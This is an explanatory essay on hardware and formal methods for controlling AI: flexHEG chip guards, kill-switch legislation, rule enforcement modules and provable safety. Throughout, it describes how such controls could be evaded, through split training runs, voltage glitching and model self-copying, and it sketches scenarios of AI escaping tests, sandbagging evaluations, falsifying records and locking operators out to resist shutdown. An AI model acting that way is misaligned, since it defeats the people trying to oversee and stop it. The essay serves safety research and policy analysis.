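A developer could try to get around the limit by stopping the 12,000 chips after 50 days, saving the weights and presenting the second half as a new project. Each half would then be within it. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would have to attach the running total to the saved weights and continue counting from there when somebody reloads them. They would also need a rule for weights that arrive from unguarded chips with no total attached.

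Another rule could restrict where a chip works. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the guarantee processor signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggled chip that could not show it was near a trusted server would stop working.

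Petrie and colleagues also describe licenses that a chip would need to run jobs above a certain size. In another scheme, which they call controlled deployment, the guarantee processor encrypts a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only particular guarded chips can decrypt them. A company could then let customers abroad run its model without letting them copy it or remove its safeguards. For instance, the guard could accept only adapters on an approved list, which would exclude the cheap ones that remove a model's safety training.

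### Sealing the box

All of these rules fail if somebody extracts the secret key, because a computer elsewhere could then sign false statements. For statements about past use, the enclosure only needs to show signs of opening, since nobody could then tamper with many chips unnoticed. Promises about future use need more protection, because a government might openly abandon an agreement and cut the guards out of its chips, and evidence of tampering would not stop it.

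The enclosure has to disable the AI chip before an intruder can bypass the guard. When its sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit erases the secret key, and it can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

False alarms would be expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century on average, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, or 1% of its hardware. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the guard, and 20% with strong political support. False alarms at that rate could therefore use up much of the extra cost that would be tolerable in typical cases.

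### How outsiders would check the guard

A state that relies on a rival's guarantee processors would need to know that they contain no hidden weakness, and the rival would need to know that the processors do not spy on it. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that each side can study it, and they want both sides to monitor the supply chain. Inspectors could also compare images of a finished chip with the open design.

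Checking the contents of the guard's firmware would be straightforward, but proving the guard's design correct would be harder than for the reactor's voting logic. The guarantee processor is general-purpose because Petrie and Aarne want it to run rules that nobody has written yet, and every new rule would need a new proof.

Where designers put the guard affects both its strength and how easily outsiders can check it. Petrie and Aarne compare four places.

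| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip or its circuit board | hardest to remove, best access to data | needs the chip maker's help and years of preparation |
| In an added or replaced component | fits existing chips | easier to detach |
| In the firmware of existing components | needs no new hardware | outsiders can hardly check firmware on a proprietary chip |
| In software on the computer that manages the chips | quickest to introduce | relies on the limited security of existing devices |

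A guard spread throughout the AI chip would be very hard to disable, but outsiders could not audit it without seeing the chip maker's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guard its own blocks on the chip, and the maker could publish the design of those blocks. A guard in a separate component would be easier to image, since it could use larger transistors than the AI chip.

### What remains to build

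In April 2025 flexHEG was a proposal with 25 design requirements, and developers had built only parts of what it needs. Some AI chips could already encrypt data while working on it, though not yet for jobs spread over several chips, and a prototype measured a chip's power use from outside. No one had yet built a complete guarantee processor, or an enclosure that could resist a determined state while letting out an AI chip's heat. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and support only simple rules.

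Petrie and Aarne wanted guards ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. That would be difficult for a guard inside the AI chip. They estimate that adding it to all leading designs might take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would stay useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so even if chip makers had started in April 2025, guarded chips would not have displaced the others before late 2028, and perhaps not until 2033. Retrofitted guards could arrive sooner, which is why so much of the design concerns plug-in components.

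### The case for rules that people can update

The "flexible" in flexHEG means that people can change its rules after the chips leave the factory. They might need to lower the limit of 10^26 operations, for example. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the limit has to fall to 10^25 to have the same effect. If the limit were stored in core rope memory or mask ROM, changing it would require replacing the hardware.

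Permanent logic can also contain mistakes, as Apple's older phones show. When an iPhone starts, it first runs a short program in read-only memory, which checks Apple's signature on the next program before running it. Apple made this start-up code permanent because an attacker who could rewrite it could remove the check. In September 2019 a security researcher who uses the name axi0mX published checkm8, which gets past the check through a flaw in the start-up code. It worked on iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Apple's newer chips did not have the flaw, but no update could fix it in phones already sold.

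The damage was limited because an attacker had to connect the phone to a computer with a cable, and the effect ended when the phone restarted. A flexHEG guard would have less protection, since the attacker might be the owner of the data center, who could spend months with the chips. An attack through an ordinary connection also might not trigger the sensors in the enclosure. If the flaw were permanent, the owner's rivals would have to demand new hardware or accept the flaw for the years that the chips stay useful.

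Petrie and colleagues therefore want regular updates. A guarantee processor might require new firmware every three months and block its chip if the owner did not install it, so that nobody could keep using an old version with a known flaw. Some devices already refuse firmware unless its version number is higher than a stored one, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version.

### The case against

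Whoever can change the guard's rules controls the guard. They could remove a limit, add a secret exception or forbid a competitor's work, and the hardware would enforce the new rules as reliably as the old ones. The Apollo 14 crew disabled the abort monitor in much the same way, by changing data that the permanent instructions read.

Under FlexHEG, the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it. The parties could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. The number of signatures required determines who can approve or block an update.

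| Signatures required | States needed to impose a rule | States needed to hold up an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures would let each state block rules it rejects. But if the chips stop without an update every three months, any one state could also use the requirement as an off switch for everybody's chips by refusing to sign. A longer interval would give the states more time to settle a dispute, but would leave known flaws in place for longer.

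Petrie and Aarne note that an update could also change who has to approve later updates. If three signatures are required, three of the states could approve an update that removes the other two. A designer could prevent this by putting the list of parties and the signature check in permanent memory and allowing updates only to the rules.

That compromise seems the most sensible, but checkm8 was a flaw in this kind of permanent signature check. The check should therefore be small enough for engineers to prove it correct before the factory makes the chip, as they did with the logic of reactor shutdown systems. A proof would still not cover physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks a signature, which can make a false signature pass.

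### Off switches in Congress and California

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. By September, several heads of AI companies were calling for slower progress, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had suggested mandatory kill switches, as the journalist Peter Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

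*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes many levels at which somebody could stop an AI system, from the power supply and the chips to the network and the software through which the system acts. Each level has an owner with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, and that owner may not be the company that developed the AI. The action can be narrow or broad at each level. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network provider can block one internet address or many.

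The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block that person's access. If an agent has escaped from a test without its operator noticing, somebody first has to find out where it is running, and then several owners may have to act together.

The House bill, H.R. 9917, does not specify a level. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty to maintain "the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down". A company could presumably meet this duty with software or a circuit breaker. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

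According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for a company that ignored an emergency order. The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. OpenAI's agent was in a test and used an unreleased model.

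In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another House proposal from Representative Kean as examples of the same idea. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September.

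California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider an off switch but did not require one, CBS News reports in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A demonstration is better evidence than a company's promise, but a switch that works in a test may fail if an AI has taken over the computer that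 operates it. The recommendations are not law, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these government plans calls for a particular physical mechanism. But Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. This is much like flexHEG's compulsory update, but with a far shorter interval.

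| Proposal | Main requirement | Kind of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | a guarantee processor and enclosure for each AI chip | physical, with updatable software |
| Nitzberg's signal | a chip that stops when messages stop | physical |
| H.R. 9917 | ability to slow or stop a system, and obedience to federal orders | procedure, with any suitable mechanism |
| California's recommendations | demonstrated ability to stop a system, outside audits, state orders | procedure, with any suitable mechanism |

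The choice between a shutdown program and a physical switch matters if the AI resists. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which opposes the House bill, opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown program behind those passwords would be useless, but a person could still open a circuit breaker by hand.

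### Copies, side effects and the person at the switch

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local switch is "probably technically trivial", because somebody can unplug a cable. But stopping an AI system everywhere would be almost impossible. A model with 8 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on a memory stick. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody knows where all the copies are. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that models with published weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. FlexHEG could keep a closed model from spreading, as long as its weights never leave guarded chips unencrypted, but it could not recall existing copies.

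A shutdown can also stop systems that have nothing to do with the incident. If a rogue agent uses 8 chips in a data center with 100,000, cutting the building's power also stops the other 99,992. The operator can avoid this only with records that show which chips the agent is using, and those records may not exist or the agent may have falsified them.

A US export rule has already caused a broad shutdown of AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarizes lawyer Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

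Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raise the same concern about the new proposals, which leave unclear who may order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. A company has reasons to wait, because a shutdown costs it money and helps its competitors. For this reason, Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even if it were easy to build. An official loses less from a shutdown but may know less about the system and learn of the incident late. California's reporting deadline is fifteen days, which is a long time when software can copy itself in minutes, and the state's experts want to shorten it to 48 hours.

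A reactor shuts down automatically when its temperature reaches a setpoint. Engineers weighed the lost electricity when they chose that setpoint, so nobody has to do it while the temperature rises. An AI off switch could work this way only if somebody defined a measurable condition to trigger it.

### Amounts of computation and the meaning of outputs

Hardware can measure how much computation a chip does, roughly where the chip is, and whose license or key it uses. These are all numbers or signatures, so engineers can state a rule about them exactly and prove that a circuit enforces it. Validating such a rule is still difficult, because the amount of computation is only a rough sign of danger. A limit on computation could permit a model that is good at breaking into computers and block one that only predicts the weather.

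Rules about the meaning of a model's outputs are harder to enforce. Suppose a model writes two 500-token programs, one to test a company's own network for weaknesses and the other to attack somebody else's. The operation counts may be almost identical, and so may the programs, because the second is an attack only if the network's owner has not agreed to it. The guarantee processor could read every token and still be unable to determine whether the owner agreed.

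A hardwired rule could require a second neural network to judge every output. The hardware would guarantee that this network had run on every output with the intended weights. But the accuracy of its judgments would depend on its training, so the hard part of the rule, judging the outputs, would still rely on learned weights.

Petrie and colleagues propose a similar rule for training, in which a guarantee processor stops the training run if the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The hardware could certify the score. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against this is a very difficult open problem. It is also difficult to check that no such training took place if the developer's data has to stay private.

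The House bill's trigger has the same problem. The bill lets officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a risky action that the developer did not intend. No sensor on a chip measures risk or the developer's intentions, so a person would have to judge both before the hardware could stop anything.

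## Fixed rules for general-purpose AI

A person judging an AI system's intentions can be slow or mistaken, and the AI may be persuasive. Some researchers would rather have people write the rules in advance and have a separate device apply them to every command, however capable the AI becomes. The robot cage's interlock works this way, but it guards only one motor. A general-purpose AI can take on almost any task described in words, so its rules would have to cover far more.

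### An enforcer between the AI and the machine

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a device and assumes that the AI is trying to cause a catastrophe, knows the safety system's full design and source code, and can find every flaw in them. The AI runs on its own computer, and its commands can reach the machine only through a second computer, which runs a "rule enforcement module". The module checks each command against the rules and the machine's current state, then passes it on, replaces it with a permitted one, or sends nothing.

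One of their examples is a car with a rule that limits the steering angle according to speed. They give no formula, but a simple one is

largest angle = *L·a* / *v*²

with the angle in radians, where *L* is the distance between the axles, *a* is the largest safe sideways acceleration and *v* is the speed. If *L* is 2.7 meters and *a* is 4 meters per second squared, the limit is about 6 degrees at 10 meters per second and 0.7 degrees at 30. If the AI asks for 5 degrees at the higher speed, the module sends 0.7 degrees to the steering.

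The rules are stored separately from the module's program. Traffic experts could write them in wording close to ordinary language, and the module would translate them into exact logic. To change a rule, an authorized person signs the new version on a computer that stays offline and is normally switched off, using a key that never leaves a small USB device. The designers can also require several people's signatures, as flexHEG does for its updates. Because the rules can be changed, their protection against the AI depends on permissions that the AI has no key to change.

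Wang and colleagues tested the module with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, which had to find a path across square maps with blocked areas. On its own, the model succeeded in 90% of attempts on 3 by 3 maps, 70% on 5 by 5 maps and 10% on 7 by 7 maps. With the module, the model always succeeded, because each illegal step was rejected with an explanation of the violation and the model could try again. In other tests, the second computer refused to load altered copies of the module or the rules and kept another program from reaching the motors.

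These results show that a rule checker can correct a weak planner and that ordinary security features work as intended. They are not evidence about the extremely intelligent attacker in the threat model, because GPT-4o-mini made mistakes but was not trying to defeat the module.

### What the proof assumes

For that attacker, Wang and colleagues rely on a mathematical proof. It starts from the assumption that people can write a set of rules *q* such that, for every command *c* and every state *s* of the machine,

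correct(*c*, *q*, *s*) is acceptable in state *s*

where "correct" stands for what the module does to a command. The proof then uses the properties of digital signatures to show that the module and rules running on the computer are the ones that people signed. It follows that every command reaching the machine is acceptable.

The part about signatures is a content check in mathematical form. Wang and colleagues openly state the assumption about the rules, and the conclusion that the commands are acceptable depends on it. They consider the completeness of the rules "not a technical issue" and leave it to experts and lawmakers. They also point out that the rules don't have to last forever, because people can update them as new risks appear.

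Updates to the rules help if people notice a risk before it causes serious harm. But the AI in this threat model is looking for a harmful command that the rules allow, and it needs only one. For example, a car that keeps its distance, brakes for obstacles and never turns sharply can still block a fire station by parking across its entrance.

The design also has a technical gap. The second computer runs Linux, and a security chip checks the operating system's signature at start-up. This confirms that the intended operating system has loaded, but that system may still have flaws. An attacker who knows every flaw could exploit one while the computer is running, without altering any signed file. Wang and colleagues assume the start-up check blocks attacks on the operating system, which conflicts with their own description of the attacker. A small circuit that enforced the rules without an operating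 system would be easier to defend.

They also exclude physical attacks, such as an AI using a robot to connect itself directly to the motors. This exclusion may be reasonable for a chatbot that controls a valve, but it is less reasonable for an AI that already directs robots or can ask people for help.

The signatures depend on mathematics that somebody might break. Wang and colleagues calculate that if 8 billion people each had a 128-core computer, they would take about 6 × 10^47 years to try every possible 256-bit key. They conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key, but this is true only if no shortcut exists. An attacker can break RSA, one of the signature methods they suggest, by factoring a large number. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every key, though still far too slow for keys of the recommended length.

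Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The weaknesses have been there since the methods were created. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether all the cryptographic methods in *Governable AI* are still sound. The newer US standards, which resist attacks by quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses, and a designer could switch to them. But if the signature check were in permanent memory, the switch would require new hardware.

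### Programs that come with proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. The AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker.

Suppose the rule is that a heater's power never exceeds 10 kilowatts. An AI might submit the program

power = min(*request*, 10)

with a proof that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them. Another program might do the same on every day but one, when it allows 12 kilowatts. That program violates the rule, so no valid proof exists, and no amount of intelligence will produce one that a correct checker accepts.

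A checker can be much simpler than the AI whose proofs it checks. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for general mathematics written in 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, and they expected AI to take over that work. AI systems have become much better at it since 2023, so the difficulty of writing proofs is now a weaker objection.

They would apply the idea widely, requiring drones to have a proof of safety to fly and AI chips to run only certified programs. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so AI tools would work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code for certification. Nobody has done this for a complete large language model.

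Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to AI that people can reliably control. They argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. The argument is sound in principle, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists, because a true property may have only proofs that are too long for anyone to write down. Without a proof, though, people are left relying on tests, which are a poor defense against an opponent who searches for untested cases.

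They also list problems that someone would have to solve first, including how to build sensors with provably correct readings and seals that detect every possible kind of tampering. They leave it to people to write the specification, with AI's help. Some of their examples are already nearly exact, such as a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also want to be able to require that an AI "never lies", which is much harder to define exactly.

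### Guarantees about a model of the world

Both researchers also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a broader family of methods. In these methods, a mathematical model predicts how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the model, the actions meet the specification.

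Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the resulting proofs are about the model and not the world. For example, the engineers behind NASA's Perseverance rover formally verified parts of its landing computer. This ruled out certain software design errors but did not guarantee that the rover would land safely on Mars.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that no model is perfect, but argues that an inexact model can still be right. Suppose a room starts at 18 to 20 °C and a heater warms it by 1 to 3 degrees an hour. After five hours, the temperature is between 23 and 35 °C. The model doesn't give an exact temperature, but it supports a guarantee that the room stays below 50 °C during that time.

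The guarantee fails if the sun also warms the room and the model leaves out the sun. Ammann therefore proposes a monitor that compares the thermometer's readings with the model's predictions. If the thermometer shows 38 °C after five hours, the model is wrong, and a simpler backup system takes over. A commenter on Ammann's post called such monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too strict, because every guarantee of this kind depends on its model. A monitor can detect when the model is wrong, though it must do so early enough for the backup to work.

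Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. This makes the aim more realistic, but for some dangers even a low probability is too high. If a DNA synthesis machine had a 1% chance of producing something dangerous with each order, it would do so about 100 times in 10,000 orders.

DNA is also the main example in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used tool for testing software. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds responds that nobody knows enough biology to prove that an arbitrary sequence is harmless to humans. He adds that a world model wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to show that the model is accurate.

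A synthesis machine could follow a simpler rule, though. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and a circuit could block the machine from making any others. The circuit would only need to compare sequences letter by letter, because the board would make the decisions that require biology. Researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for the board's decision.

Other critics doubt that such proofs are possible even in principle. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This matters more for a proof meant to cover everything a superintelligent AI might invent than for a limit on a motor's current, where it is hardly a worry.

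Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the theory of computation that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. If a checker could decide whether any given program will ever do harm, it could also decide whether any harmless program *P* finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs *P* and then does something harmful, since that program does harm exactly when *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide whether a program finishes for all programs.

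*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research center at Cambridge, objects to popular summaries that treated the original paper as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. Turing's result rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. A checker can reject any program that comes without a proof, though it will then reject some safe programs too. A fuse has an even easier task, because it doesn't have to predict what any program will do.

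### Physical limits as a backstop

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, takes the difficulty of specifying harm as a reason to limit what machines can physically do. Young treats harm as an uncertain quantity *O* and the AI's specification as a source of information *S* about it, and argues that

*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the information needed to determine whether something is harmful, and *I*(*O*; *S*) is how much of that information the specification supplies. If half of all requests are harmful, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit, and a specification that classifies 90% of both harmful and harmless requests correctly supplies about 0.53 bits.

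*I*(*O*; *S*) can equal *H*(*O*) if the specification settles every case. Young's strict inequality relies on the premise that harm is ambiguous or depends on context that no specification fully captures. That premise is plausible for a question about a lethal dose, which a nurse or a murderer could ask in the same words, but it does not apply to a limit on electric current.

As a backstop, Young proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker trips on excess current regardless of any instructions. A 5-kilogram robot arm moving at 2 meters per second has 10 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.25 meters per second it has 0.16 joules, so a collision does much less damage, even if the software directs the arm to hit someone. But the slow arm can still hand a patient the wrong pill. Young's work is conceptual so far, with no device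 built. It also concerns AI with a body, and limiting force would not prevent an AI from sending a harmful email.

### A rule has to be stated before anyone can wire it

The difficulty of stating rules is central to *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building AI as a tool that shows people plans and leaves them to act, as Google Maps does with routes. Yudkowsky replied that an instruction such as "just make suggestions" sounds simple only because it is in English, and that a programmer would have to write down what counts as a good explanation to the user.

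An AI scored on the accuracy of its predictions might make a gloomy prediction that comes true because the user believes it and gives up, while one scored on how well things turn out might tell the user something false that leads to a good result. Yudkowsky did not claim that either failure was certain, only that the English phrase had obscured the choice between these two ways of scoring.

In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested hardwiring an AI to be naive about how easily it could manipulate its user. Yudkowsky objected to the word "hardwiring" because putting a line of code in a circuit does not make it clearer or more forceful, and anyone who can't say how to do something in software can't say how to do it in hardware either. A capable agent could also act outside the circuit, for instance by having an unrestricted copy of itself built elsewhere.

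Another reader replied with the example of a fuse. A program can read a current meter and shut the system down when the current is too high, but engineers rarely rely on the program alone, because software fails more often than a fuse and is easier to subvert. No program can stop a fuse from melting, though someone could still bypass it with a thick wire. Yudkowsky agreed that the hardware version might be more secure against some design errors.

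The two positions are compatible. The fuse enforces a rule better than software does, but engineers must first know how to state the rule. How useful hardwiring is for a general-purpose AI therefore depends on whether engineers can state the rules they want enforced.

### "Draw no more than 10 kilowatts"

Electric power is voltage times current, and cheap sensors measure both. At 230 volts, 10 kilowatts is about 43 amperes. A 10-kilowatt limit also needs a time interval, because many machines draw a brief surge when they start. An exact version might allow no more than 10,000 joules in any one second, an average of 10 kilowatts.

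A circuit can measure the power a thousand times a second, add up the energy used during the last second, and open a switch if the total gets too high. It has to allow for the time the switch takes to open. If the cable can deliver at most 40 kilowatts and the switch takes 0.05 seconds, up to 2,000 joules can still get through. To keep the total within 10,000 joules, the circuit must therefore act slightly before it reaches 8,000. Engineers can prove that a design does this for every possible sequence of readings, but they have to test the sensors and the switch.

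Whether the rule covers every relevant action depends on what it is meant to limit. If it limits one cabinet of computers, an inspector can check that all the electricity comes through one cable and that the cabinet contains no battery. If it limits an AI system, the same switch may not be enough, because the AI could rent computers in another city or persuade someone to connect a second supply, and so use more than 10 kilowatts in total even though the circuit still worked perfectly.

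The limit also has little to do with most kinds of harm. A server with eight powerful AI chips uses roughly ten kilowatts and can run a very capable model, which needs only a tiny part of that power to write a fraudulent message.

### "Do not deceive the user"

To enforce this rule, a circuit would need information about what is true, what the user believes, and perhaps what the AI was trying to achieve. The circuit can read the text the AI sends, but that text does not directly contain this information.

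Replacing the rule with "send no false sentences" would still allow deception, even with a perfect database of facts. A seller's AI could truthfully write that a used car passed its last inspection and leave out that the inspection was four years ago. The replacement would also forbid honest mistakes and fiction that the user asked for.

Another approach is to measure the user's beliefs before and after the conversation and require that they become more accurate. The user would have to answer questions about every relevant fact, and somebody would need to know the right answers. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could write a specification that keeps an AI from exploiting human psychology, or a model of psychology reliable enough to support a proof. It is easy to find limits that are certain to contain a room's temperature, but limits certain to contain a person's reaction to a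 message might include almost any reaction, in which case a proof based on them would be useless.

A second neural network could look for signs of deception in the AI's text or in its internal calculations. But hardware could guarantee only that this network examined every message, not that its results were correct.

Even a good detector of deception would have to cover much more than one cable, because the AI can mislead someone with a chart, by leaving something out, or through a person who believes its claims and repeats them. Blocking every message would prevent deception by text but would make the AI useless to the user.

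Designers can still take a small part of a vague aim and turn it into an exact rule.

| Aim | Exact rule for part of it | Harm that the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users about being filmed | the camera gets power only through a circuit that also lights a lamp | misuse of a recording that the user agreed to |
| Do not deceive customers about their money | the screen shows the balance directly from the bank's records | bad advice about how to spend it |
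| Never make a dangerous pathogen | the machine makes only approved DNA sequences | a sequence that the board wrongly approved |
| Drive safely | the steering angle stays below a limit for each speed | a gentle turn towards a pedestrian |

The camera lamp doesn't depend on the AI being honest, because the user can look at the lamp instead of asking the AI. A designer can provide similar indicators for other facts that a sensor or a trusted record can supply. No sensor or record shows whether an AI's legal advice is sound, so the user has to trust the AI or ask a lawyer.
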